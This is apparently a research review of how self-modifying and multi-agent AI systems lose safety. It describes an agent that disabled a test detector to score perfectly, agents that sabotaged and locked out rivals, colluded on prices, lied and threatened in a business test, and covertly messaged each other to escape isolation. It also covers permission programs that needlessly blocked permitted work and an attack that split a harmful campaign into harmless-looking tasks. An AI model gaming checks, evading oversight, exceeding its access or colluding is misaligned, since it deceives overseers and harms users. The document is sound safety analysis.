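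Real changes are not independent, because the same model usually writes every edit in a run and its habits affect them all. If half of all editing models are careless and remove the safeguard in 2% of changes, while the other half never remove it, the average risk per change is still 1%. The safeguard then survives 80 changes in 20% of runs with a careless editor and in every run with a careful one, or 60% of runs overall. A single large rewrite can also remove several safeguards at once.

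Losing one safeguard can also make losing the next more likely. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that drift from their rules because breaking them repeatedly brings high rewards. But a later edit may restore a safeguard that an earlier one removed. The 45% is therefore an illustration of how risks accumulate, not a prediction of what any real agent will do.

### Four routes to misevolution

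In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in agents that retrain their model, accumulate memory, acquire tools or rearrange their workflow.

For the *model* route, the researchers tested models before and after training on material the models had produced themselves. In a system called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. In AgentGen, a model generates planning tasks and trains on those. Safety fell in every model tested from both systems. Some of the Absolute-Zero models had never had chat training, so their results provide little evidence about how well refusals learned in training last, but AgentGen's chat-trained Llama 3.1 70B also became less safe.

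A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and chooses its training tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites. As with training that people design, safety declined even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in Absolute-Zero, where researchers measured safety every 10 steps over 200 steps.

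To test the *memory* route, the researchers had a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed.

A second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a record of past actions in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent then reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models of 2025 made many unsafe choices when given the records and none without them. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows that a misleading memory can cause a strong model to act unsafely, but it doesn't measure how often agents build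 such a memory.

In a simulation where a customer-service agent did build its own, its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then abruptly got worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

In one of the two experiments on the *tool* route, an agent first did a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive of files. It then got a similar task in which using the tool carelessly could do damage, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent left out a check when using a sound one. These results have no baseline, and an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistakes. They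 therefore show that self-made tools are often insecure, but not that reusing them makes an agent less safe.

In the other tool experiment, the researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. The experiment involves an attacker, so it is closer to prompt injection than to the other forms of misevolution.

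For the *workflow* route, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps an agent used for small programming exercises. The winning workflow produced three independent answers and had the model combine or choose among them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the workflow looked harmless.

Choosing one answer from three may explain much of this fall. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%. A final step that picks a detailed answer over a refusal would then refuse about 5% of the time, even if the model were no more willing to help on any single try. Models tend to refuse the same requests each time, so the close match with the measured rate is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how an ordinary method for raising accuracy can weaken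 a safeguard that works only some of the time.

### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried simple fixes for most of these problems. For memory, they told the agent to treat its records as references and make its own decision. For the workflow, they told the model to consider safety when it combined the answers.

| | Before | After self-modification | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
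| Memory: harmful coding requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs recovered only about 20% to 38% of what the agents had lost. For the model route, a round of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes acting earlier, by keeping the parts of the network that support safety close to their original state while the rest trains.

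Telling agents to assess outside code before adopting it worked better. Refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both still accepted nearly a third. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers recommend scanning the code for flaws and checking it again each time it is reused, but didn't test this.

### Lessons from harmless work

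Memory also makes prompts longer, and length alone can change a model's behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of the stored lessons in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents did only harmless tasks and stored short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, with either relevant lessons or extra instructions of the same length in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of BrowserART's harmful browser tasks on which each model behaved unsafely.

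| | No memory | With stored lessons | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons made every model less safe, while the extra text made little difference. Claude's five-point rise, measured on 100 tasks, could be chance, but in a related experiment with a fixed memory, all seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. Safety did not recover as the agents gained experience and was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

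Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the lessons, since agents learn from a successful task how to proceed but not when to stop. Storing examples of refusals kept unsafe behaviour down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

These results seem to contradict the cold-start experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which ordinary tasks made agents safer. The agents in those experiments had the whole earlier conversation in their prompt, whereas Zhao and colleagues stored condensed procedures and retrieved the ones most relevant to the harmful task. A procedure for filling in a web form may be more useful for filling in a harmful form than an old conversation about something else. Neither study compared the two kinds of history directly.

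Procedures that an agent saves while doing harmful tasks can lead it to cause harm later, during harmless ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents do nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks while saving reusable procedures, called skills. They then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agents three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. For example, an agent asked for a project's standard setup could install a script that sent private files to an outside address.

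When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Lessons from harmless work therefore seem to make agents more likely to follow harmful requests, but rarely make them do harm without being asked. All of these agents ran MiniMax-M2.7, so results may differ for other models.

On one agent, OpenClaw, checking each skill both when the agent wrote it and when it retrieved it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also cut completion of harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that preserved useful steps more carefully kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

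### A perfect score without a fix

Self-modification can also damage the measurement that guides it. The clearest example comes from an extra experiment with the DGM. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up its tool use. It wrote a command to run tests and then a report that they had passed, without running anything. The researchers set the DGM to reduce this behaviour over 150 rounds, scoring each agent on three programming tasks.

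The score depended on markers that the scaffold added to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the checking program counted this as an invented tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding invented calls, and up to 2 if it also used real tools throughout.

One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checking program then found no invented calls, although the model could still make them. Another agent made some real progress but scored 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have favoured the agent that had disabled the check.

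Selection would favour the edit whether or not the agent intended to deceive. A comment in the agent's code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured log format, so it could have been ordinary tidying that happened to stop the detector from working.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They found that objective hacking was more common when the functions were visible, but they give no rates. Hiding the functions did not prevent this case, because the functions relied on markers in code that the agent could edit. A check is safer if the agent cannot access either the scoring program or the evidence it reads.

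### Why known failures persist

A failure can persist after it is found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a failure is found, using small programs that decide whether an action is allowed. Language models repeatedly edited these programs, mostly to make them cheaper to run, while the models stayed fixed. Every run began with a correct program, and a separate record of each program's actions showed whether it had done anything unauthorised or failed to do permitted work.

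In one example, the original program checks the permission service before every protected action. An edited version saves the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. It passes all the tests and makes fewer checks. Later, the service adds a feature that lets users delegate permissions to one another. Someone can now withdraw a permission without changing the token, and while the original program still works correctly, the edited one keeps using the old result.

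The researchers introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The failures were clearly not independent, because one change in the outside world broke nearly all the programs GPT-5.6 Sol had edited at once.

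The unsafe programs could stay in use because the system chose among saved programs by their old scores. In 48 runs that used parts of the DGM and a similar system, selecting by old scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use, even after 100 edits. Every one of those archives of saved programs also contained a correct program. The next table compares keeping the old scores with rerunning the tests, after 60 edits in each case.

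| Out of 48 programs | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on new combinations of events | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on new combinations of events | 6 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores solved the problem on the main tests, but a few programs still failed when familiar events occurred in new combinations. Retesting the program about to run removed all the unsafe programs from use on the main tests, whereas retesting only the program that the model would edit next left just as many in use.

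Failures also persisted when the system rejected every proposed replacement and kept the current program, which had also failed. To isolate the effect of this rule, the researchers gave the same failed programs, proposals and test results to two versions of the system, one that kept the current program and one that returned to the original. In the 14 cases where the current program and every proposal failed, returning to the original always restored safety, while keeping the current program never did.

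The models recovered more often when they edited the original program than when they edited the failed code. Of the same 42 failures, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with only one when the models edited the original. The difference varied by model, and one of the three repaired its programs from either starting point. The failed code may contain a mistaken assumption that is absent from the original and persists through each attempted repair.

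Keeping the programs safe did not require giving up the improvements. In a larger experiment over 12 rounds, running the full tests every time produced correct final programs that needed, on average, over 43% fewer resources than the originals. Returning to an earlier program that passed the current tests worked equally well. These savings exclude the resources used for testing, which could outweigh them for a program that runs only a few times.

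These experiments had advantages that may be missing in real use. The original program was known to be correct, the rules were precise, and the tests checked them accurately. The shop's owner may have no correct original to return to and no complete list of the refunds the agent should refuse.

### Reasons for less concern

People can read and reverse changes to code, which offers some protection. In the DGM experiment, the researchers found the missing markers by examining the agent's edits, and the archive records where every version came from. But reading is less useful when each part looks harmless, as in AFlow's workflow, and nobody can read a change to a model's weights. A saved history doesn't ensure a repair either. In the permission experiments, the archive already contained a correct program, but the selection rule did not select it.

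Developers can also include safety in the score used to select modifications. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) selects scaffolds based on how well they resist attacks and complete useful work, and uses separate tasks for the final test. *SHE* (2026) evolves the safety layer. Self-modification could therefore make an agent safer, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest for the DGM.

Adding safety to the score does not guarantee improvement. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved coding agents for both function and security. Agents that changed their parts separately raised a combined score from 43.3 to 58.3, but one that rewrote everything at once fell to 35.0 because it had overfitted to the tasks used in the search. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a corrupted benchmark can also pass flaws on to later versions of an agent, and that these flaws often persist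 after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

Many of these studies tested weak models, which is another reason to be cautious about the results. Most of the models Shao and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost fewer points than the other models in the browser test, but it also started with a lower rate of unsafe behaviour, and that rate rose by a similar proportion to GPT-4o's. In the permission experiments, the most recent editing model produced the most unsafe programs, perhaps because it found savings that the others missed.

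*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 as personal assistants. It compared assistants that could change their own instructions, memory or tools during ordinary tasks with identical assistants that could not. The self-modifying assistants completed more of the final tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%) but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed assistants failed none.

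The gap of 316 to zero exaggerates the risk, because the researchers searched for tasks that only the self-modifying assistant would fail. Across all the task versions they tried, the self-modifying assistant failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the fixed one 833 times (24%). This comparison is also skewed, because the search kept rewriting tasks to bring out failures. The results are good evidence that self-modification can cause harm in newer models, but they don't show how often it would in normal use.

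Tools were the most common source of failure in the selected tests. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked. Monitoring Kimi's written reasoning prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs and raised false alarms on 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well for tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know how well their safe behaviour would last.

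### Comparison with a fixed model

A chat-only model without memory cannot lose its safety in these ways between releases, although people may find new jailbreaks. Its developer can weaken its refusals while training the next version, but a release is a natural point to test again. A self-modifying agent, by contrast, may produce a new version after every job.

A system that does not modify itself cannot correct its own faults, and it may become unsafe when its surroundings change. In one of the permission experiments, a change in the rules made every saved program invalid, including the original, and the only safe option was to stop until a new program passed the tests.

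The shop could get some of the stability of a fixed model by having its agent edit a copy of itself, which the owner puts into use only after testing. This would work well for changes to tools and scaffold code, which can wait a day or a week. It would be harder for memory, because an agent often needs a new note, such as a customer's changed address, in its next task.

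## What changes when agents work in groups?

Developers can also change what a system does by running several agents at once. A group can do more work than one agent, but it can fail in ways that tests of a single agent would miss.

### What a team adds to capability

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a coordinating team with agents working independently. The team's 45 agents, all running Claude Mythos Preview with the same prompt, looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They used a shared forum to coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

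| | Coordinating team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The team found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories, the main folders to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Inside those folders, the team found roughly 133 flaws, or 4.9 for every million tokens it used in total. Anthropic considers this comparable to the independent agents' rate.

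The team's lead is therefore roughly the product of 4.2 for the extra tokens, which is due to scale, 2 for the wider search and 1.5 for the higher yield in the core code. Coordination may have contributed to the wider search, because the agents chose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But independent agents might also have found more if Anthropic had let them search everywhere. The higher yield in the core code is the best evidence that coordination helps on the same code, but it comes from a single comparison in which one side had only 21 finds.

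The team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 appearing in both sets. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the independent agents added only nine flaws that the team had missed.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that coordination may add little to finding flaws in code, because an agent can often find a flaw by reading one piece of code without help from other agents. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where a group can take many actions before defenders respond and can combine flaws that different members found.

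Coordination is harder when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Giving some teams fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

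### Why safe members may not make a safe group

Suppose the shop's owner lets each of two agents refund up to £100 without approval. A customer complains to one agent about a late delivery and to the other about a damaged box, and each agent refunds £90. Both agents stay within their limit, but the customer receives £180 without the owner's approval. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem, because the limit applies to each agent while the owner cares about the total.

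*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four ways in which a group can be involved in a failure. An *inherited* failure would happen much the same way with one agent. An *amplified* failure is possible with one agent but becomes more likely or more harmful in a group, as when one agent passes a prompt injection to others. A *composition-induced* failure, such as the double refund, appears only when the parts combine. A *structurally multi-agent* failure, such as price fixing, has no single-agent version. Yang and colleagues add that interaction can reduce risk. The shop's second agent, for instance, could check the first one's refunds.

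### Accepting correction alone but not together

Corrigibility, the willingness to accept human correction, may not carry over from individual agents to groups. A standard model of corrigibility is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Acting has the same value *u* for the agent and the person, but the agent is unsure what *u* is. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. This is never less than E[*u*], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off.

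Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to groups and to people who make mistakes. If the agent's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a single agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent therefore defers when it is unsure about the action and trusts the person's judgement.

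An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives a simple example of what can go wrong with two agents. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system therefore does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, so the same two systems may or may not defer to humans, depending on what they expect of each other.

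In the published version, waiting together is not even stable. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if only that one runs, and the other's to be worth −0.48 if only the other runs. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so either agent would wait if it were the only one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. The table shows the agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

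| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39), because the manager might run only the other campaign if agent 1 waits. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Both therefore act, with expected payoffs of −0.10 for agent 1 and 0.10 for agent 2, when each could have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

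Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility does carry over to groups of any size when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. They call this case a knife-edge and report that corrigibility fails under several other ways of combining the values. For example, a fixed bonus of 0.15 for acting together moves an agent with a mean of 0.4 past the threshold. But an agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait, so small departures from addition only affect agents that were already close to acting. The failure also depends on the manager's mistakes, because in this model neither agent would ever lose anything by waiting for a manager who always chose the best option.

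The proof shows that a group can lose a safety property that each member has, but not how often this happens. It covers two agents that choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and answer to one person. They also calculate payoffs exactly, which language models don't. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), gives some grounds for optimism by working out what an agent facing an adversary would have to believe to remain corrigible.

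### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested real language models on 12 jobs. The same model did each job once as a single agent and once as an organisation of agents with different roles.

Ten of the jobs were consulting projects based on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. One was to plan how a regional bank could raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. In the organisation, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing. The other two jobs were to write software. One program recommended news articles and could gain views by promoting misinformation, and the other decided which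 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis and could save money by missing cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting projects, a language model graded ethics from 1 to 7 by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher. They also refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed refusals.

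People who rated 74 of the proposals also gave single agents higher scores than organisations, though the gap was somewhat smaller than in the language model's grades. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the language model gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did that task without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When some agents raised concerns, the others ignored those agents and left them off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy.

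These explanations are plausible, but reading transcripts cannot establish a cause. A direct test would be to give every agent the full brief and check whether the gap closes.

A newer model narrowed the gap in only some settings. The table shows how far organisations scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
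| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1, both alone and in an organisation. The improvement was the same in both settings, so the gap between the settings remained. Shen and colleagues found this by estimating the interaction between model and group, as other researchers have done for model and scaffold.

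OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between groups and single agents. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both conditions, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its organisations ineffective. Whether groups behave worse than single agents therefore depends on the model and the job.

### When one refusal is not enough

One agent's refusal protects a group only if it stops the other agents from doing the task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested five group designs on harmful requests. In one run, the coordinating agent recognised the harmful purpose, but an agent that had seen only its own step still carried it out. In another, an agent that had seen the whole request refused it, and the coordinator gave the task to a different agent, which completed it.

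A request is more likely to go through when a coordinator can try it on several agents. Suppose each agent refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time, and the coordinator tries up to five agents. If their decisions are independent, all five refuse with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The request then goes through about 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single agent. Copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, which would bring the figure closer to 10%.

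Attackers have exploited this weakness outside the laboratory. Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks. Other Claude agents then carried them out, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the tasks were parts of an attack.

### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model have the same weights and often nearly the same prompt, so they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents in several runs of a writing workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or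 a compiler that can compile itself.

This similarity matters when agents check each other's decisions. Suppose the refund agent misjudges 10% of complaints, and an equally accurate agent checks its decisions. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of complaints, but if they always misjudge the same complaints, both will be wrong about 10% and the check will catch no mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats joint failure among agents with the same base model as an established problem. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family for this reason.

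Agents that behave alike can also overload shared resources. Anthropic had agents that could not communicate submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. But the overload may be due to the agents' incentives as much as to their sharing a model, because frequent requests would benefit any agent whose rivals held back, and different models might have done the same.

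Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It does not compare this variation across model generations. Greater capability alone seems unlikely to make agents more varied, since they could still be copies of the same model.

### Fixing prices

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In economic theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

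After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because sellers of identical products would also charge the same price under fierce competition. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price stayed above cost, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

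Training an agent to protect itself from others can also make it treat them worse. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this behaviour to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

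### Three agents, one program

In Anthropic's best-known group experiment, three copies of a model had to translate the same program, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none knew the others existed, and each had enough access to lock the others out. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Every model tested soon treated the others as deliberately obstructive and resorted to sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Some episodes ended when one agent locked out the rest, when all but one gave up, or when the agents agreed to a truce. In the other episodes, the agents never settled the conflict.

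Newer models were much better at ending the conflict. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end, while 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many successful episodes, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was because it includes episodes in which one agent won by force and then reversed its actions. A more capable model can also take forceful action sooner. In a real company, a lockout could do damage before the agents made peace.

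A truce between agents may also fail the users who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language ran fastest. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but favored Rust, by its own expectation, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and that none of them had agreed to the contest.

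### Trusting too much and too little

Agents in a group also have to decide which reports to trust. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options such as travel routes, using reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts. One was programmed to give false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough for it to detect contradictions. When that rate was set higher, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

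Another test posed the opposite problem, in which the group needed to listen to one dissenting member. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed which was right. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so most of these models could solve the problem, but their groups usually failed to pool the facts.

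Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would help with the lying scout but hurt in the group decision. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust without becoming more or less trusting across the board. Even so, its groups were wrong about 15% of the time on problems that one fully informed agent could solve.

### What a fair comparison needs

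Anthropic gave the three agents incompatible tasks and the access they needed to attack one another, so an obvious objection is that the company created the conflict. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the experiment shows how a conflict develops but not how often one would occur in practice. A security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* calls the conflict a foreseeable outcome of giving autonomous systems competing goals and the means to act.

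Given this objection, the results cannot be used to estimate everyday risk. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but it describes no specific case. Still, two employees can easily give agents conflicting instructions without knowing it. The set-up alone also did not determine the outcome, since every agent could have stopped and asked a person at the start, and different models responded differently.

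The experiment also lacks a single-agent baseline, so it cannot show how much of the aggression depended on other agents. One useful comparison would be to give a single agent all three requests and record whether it asks which language to use. Another would be to have an ordinary program repeatedly overwrite one agent's work. If the agent attacked that program just as readily, the problem would be more in how it deals with obstacles than in the presence of other agents.

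A fair baseline generally gives one agent the same model, task, information, tools, permissions and total budget as the group. The group decision test comes close on information, because the single agent receives every fact that anyone in the group has. Shen and colleagues gave their single agent the list of roles and, in the software tasks, extra iterations. The search for security flaws is the weakest comparison, because both the budget and the search area differed.

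Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of failures that a group might inherit from a single agent or amplify, but only six included a single-agent comparison. A single agent cannot serve as a baseline for failures such as price fixing, so researchers should keep the group and change how its members interact. Anthropic did this when it removed the private channel from its market. Of the 36 evaluations that needed this kind of comparison, 12 had one.

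Existing tests also rarely cover groups whose members come and go. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations in detail, and 42 of them kept the same members throughout. The other two let agents create new agents, but under a single administrator. An agent that trades or negotiates for its owner will often deal with strangers' agents, which may run on other models and follow instructions hidden from it.

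## Do agents that help each other improve change the safety picture?

Agents in a group can divide up a job, and they can also make one another better at it by sharing what they find, passing on tools or supplying training material. Mistakes and bad habits can spread in the same ways. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their findings and attacked another company.

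### Three kinds of help

Suppose the shop's refund agent works out a quick way to match orders to payments, but the method overlooks cancelled orders. If the refund agent describes the method to another agent, that agent may make the same mistake until the job ends. If the refund agent saves the method as a script in a shared folder, every agent that runs the script will repeat the mistake, including agents that join months later. If a developer trains a new model on records of this work, the model may overlook cancelled orders in every shop that uses it.

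| Kind of help | How long the effect lasts | How a fault could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing findings during a task | Until the task ends or someone deletes the messages | Through agents that read a message and believe it |
| Passing on tools or code | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Through every agent that runs the code |
| Training on another agent's output | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Through every copy of the trained model |

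Training may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) cites evidence that models can encode undesirable traits in output that looks random, such as sequences of numbers. It warns that if a system picks up a fault this way, people may be unable to trace it to any one model.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests that included ExploitGym. In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone and without open internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

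The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could retrieve the flag by exploiting the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

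On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found an unapproved way to leave messages for other agents and asked them for ideas. According to METR, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, more than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the investigators' main set of transcripts from the board came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 10% came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

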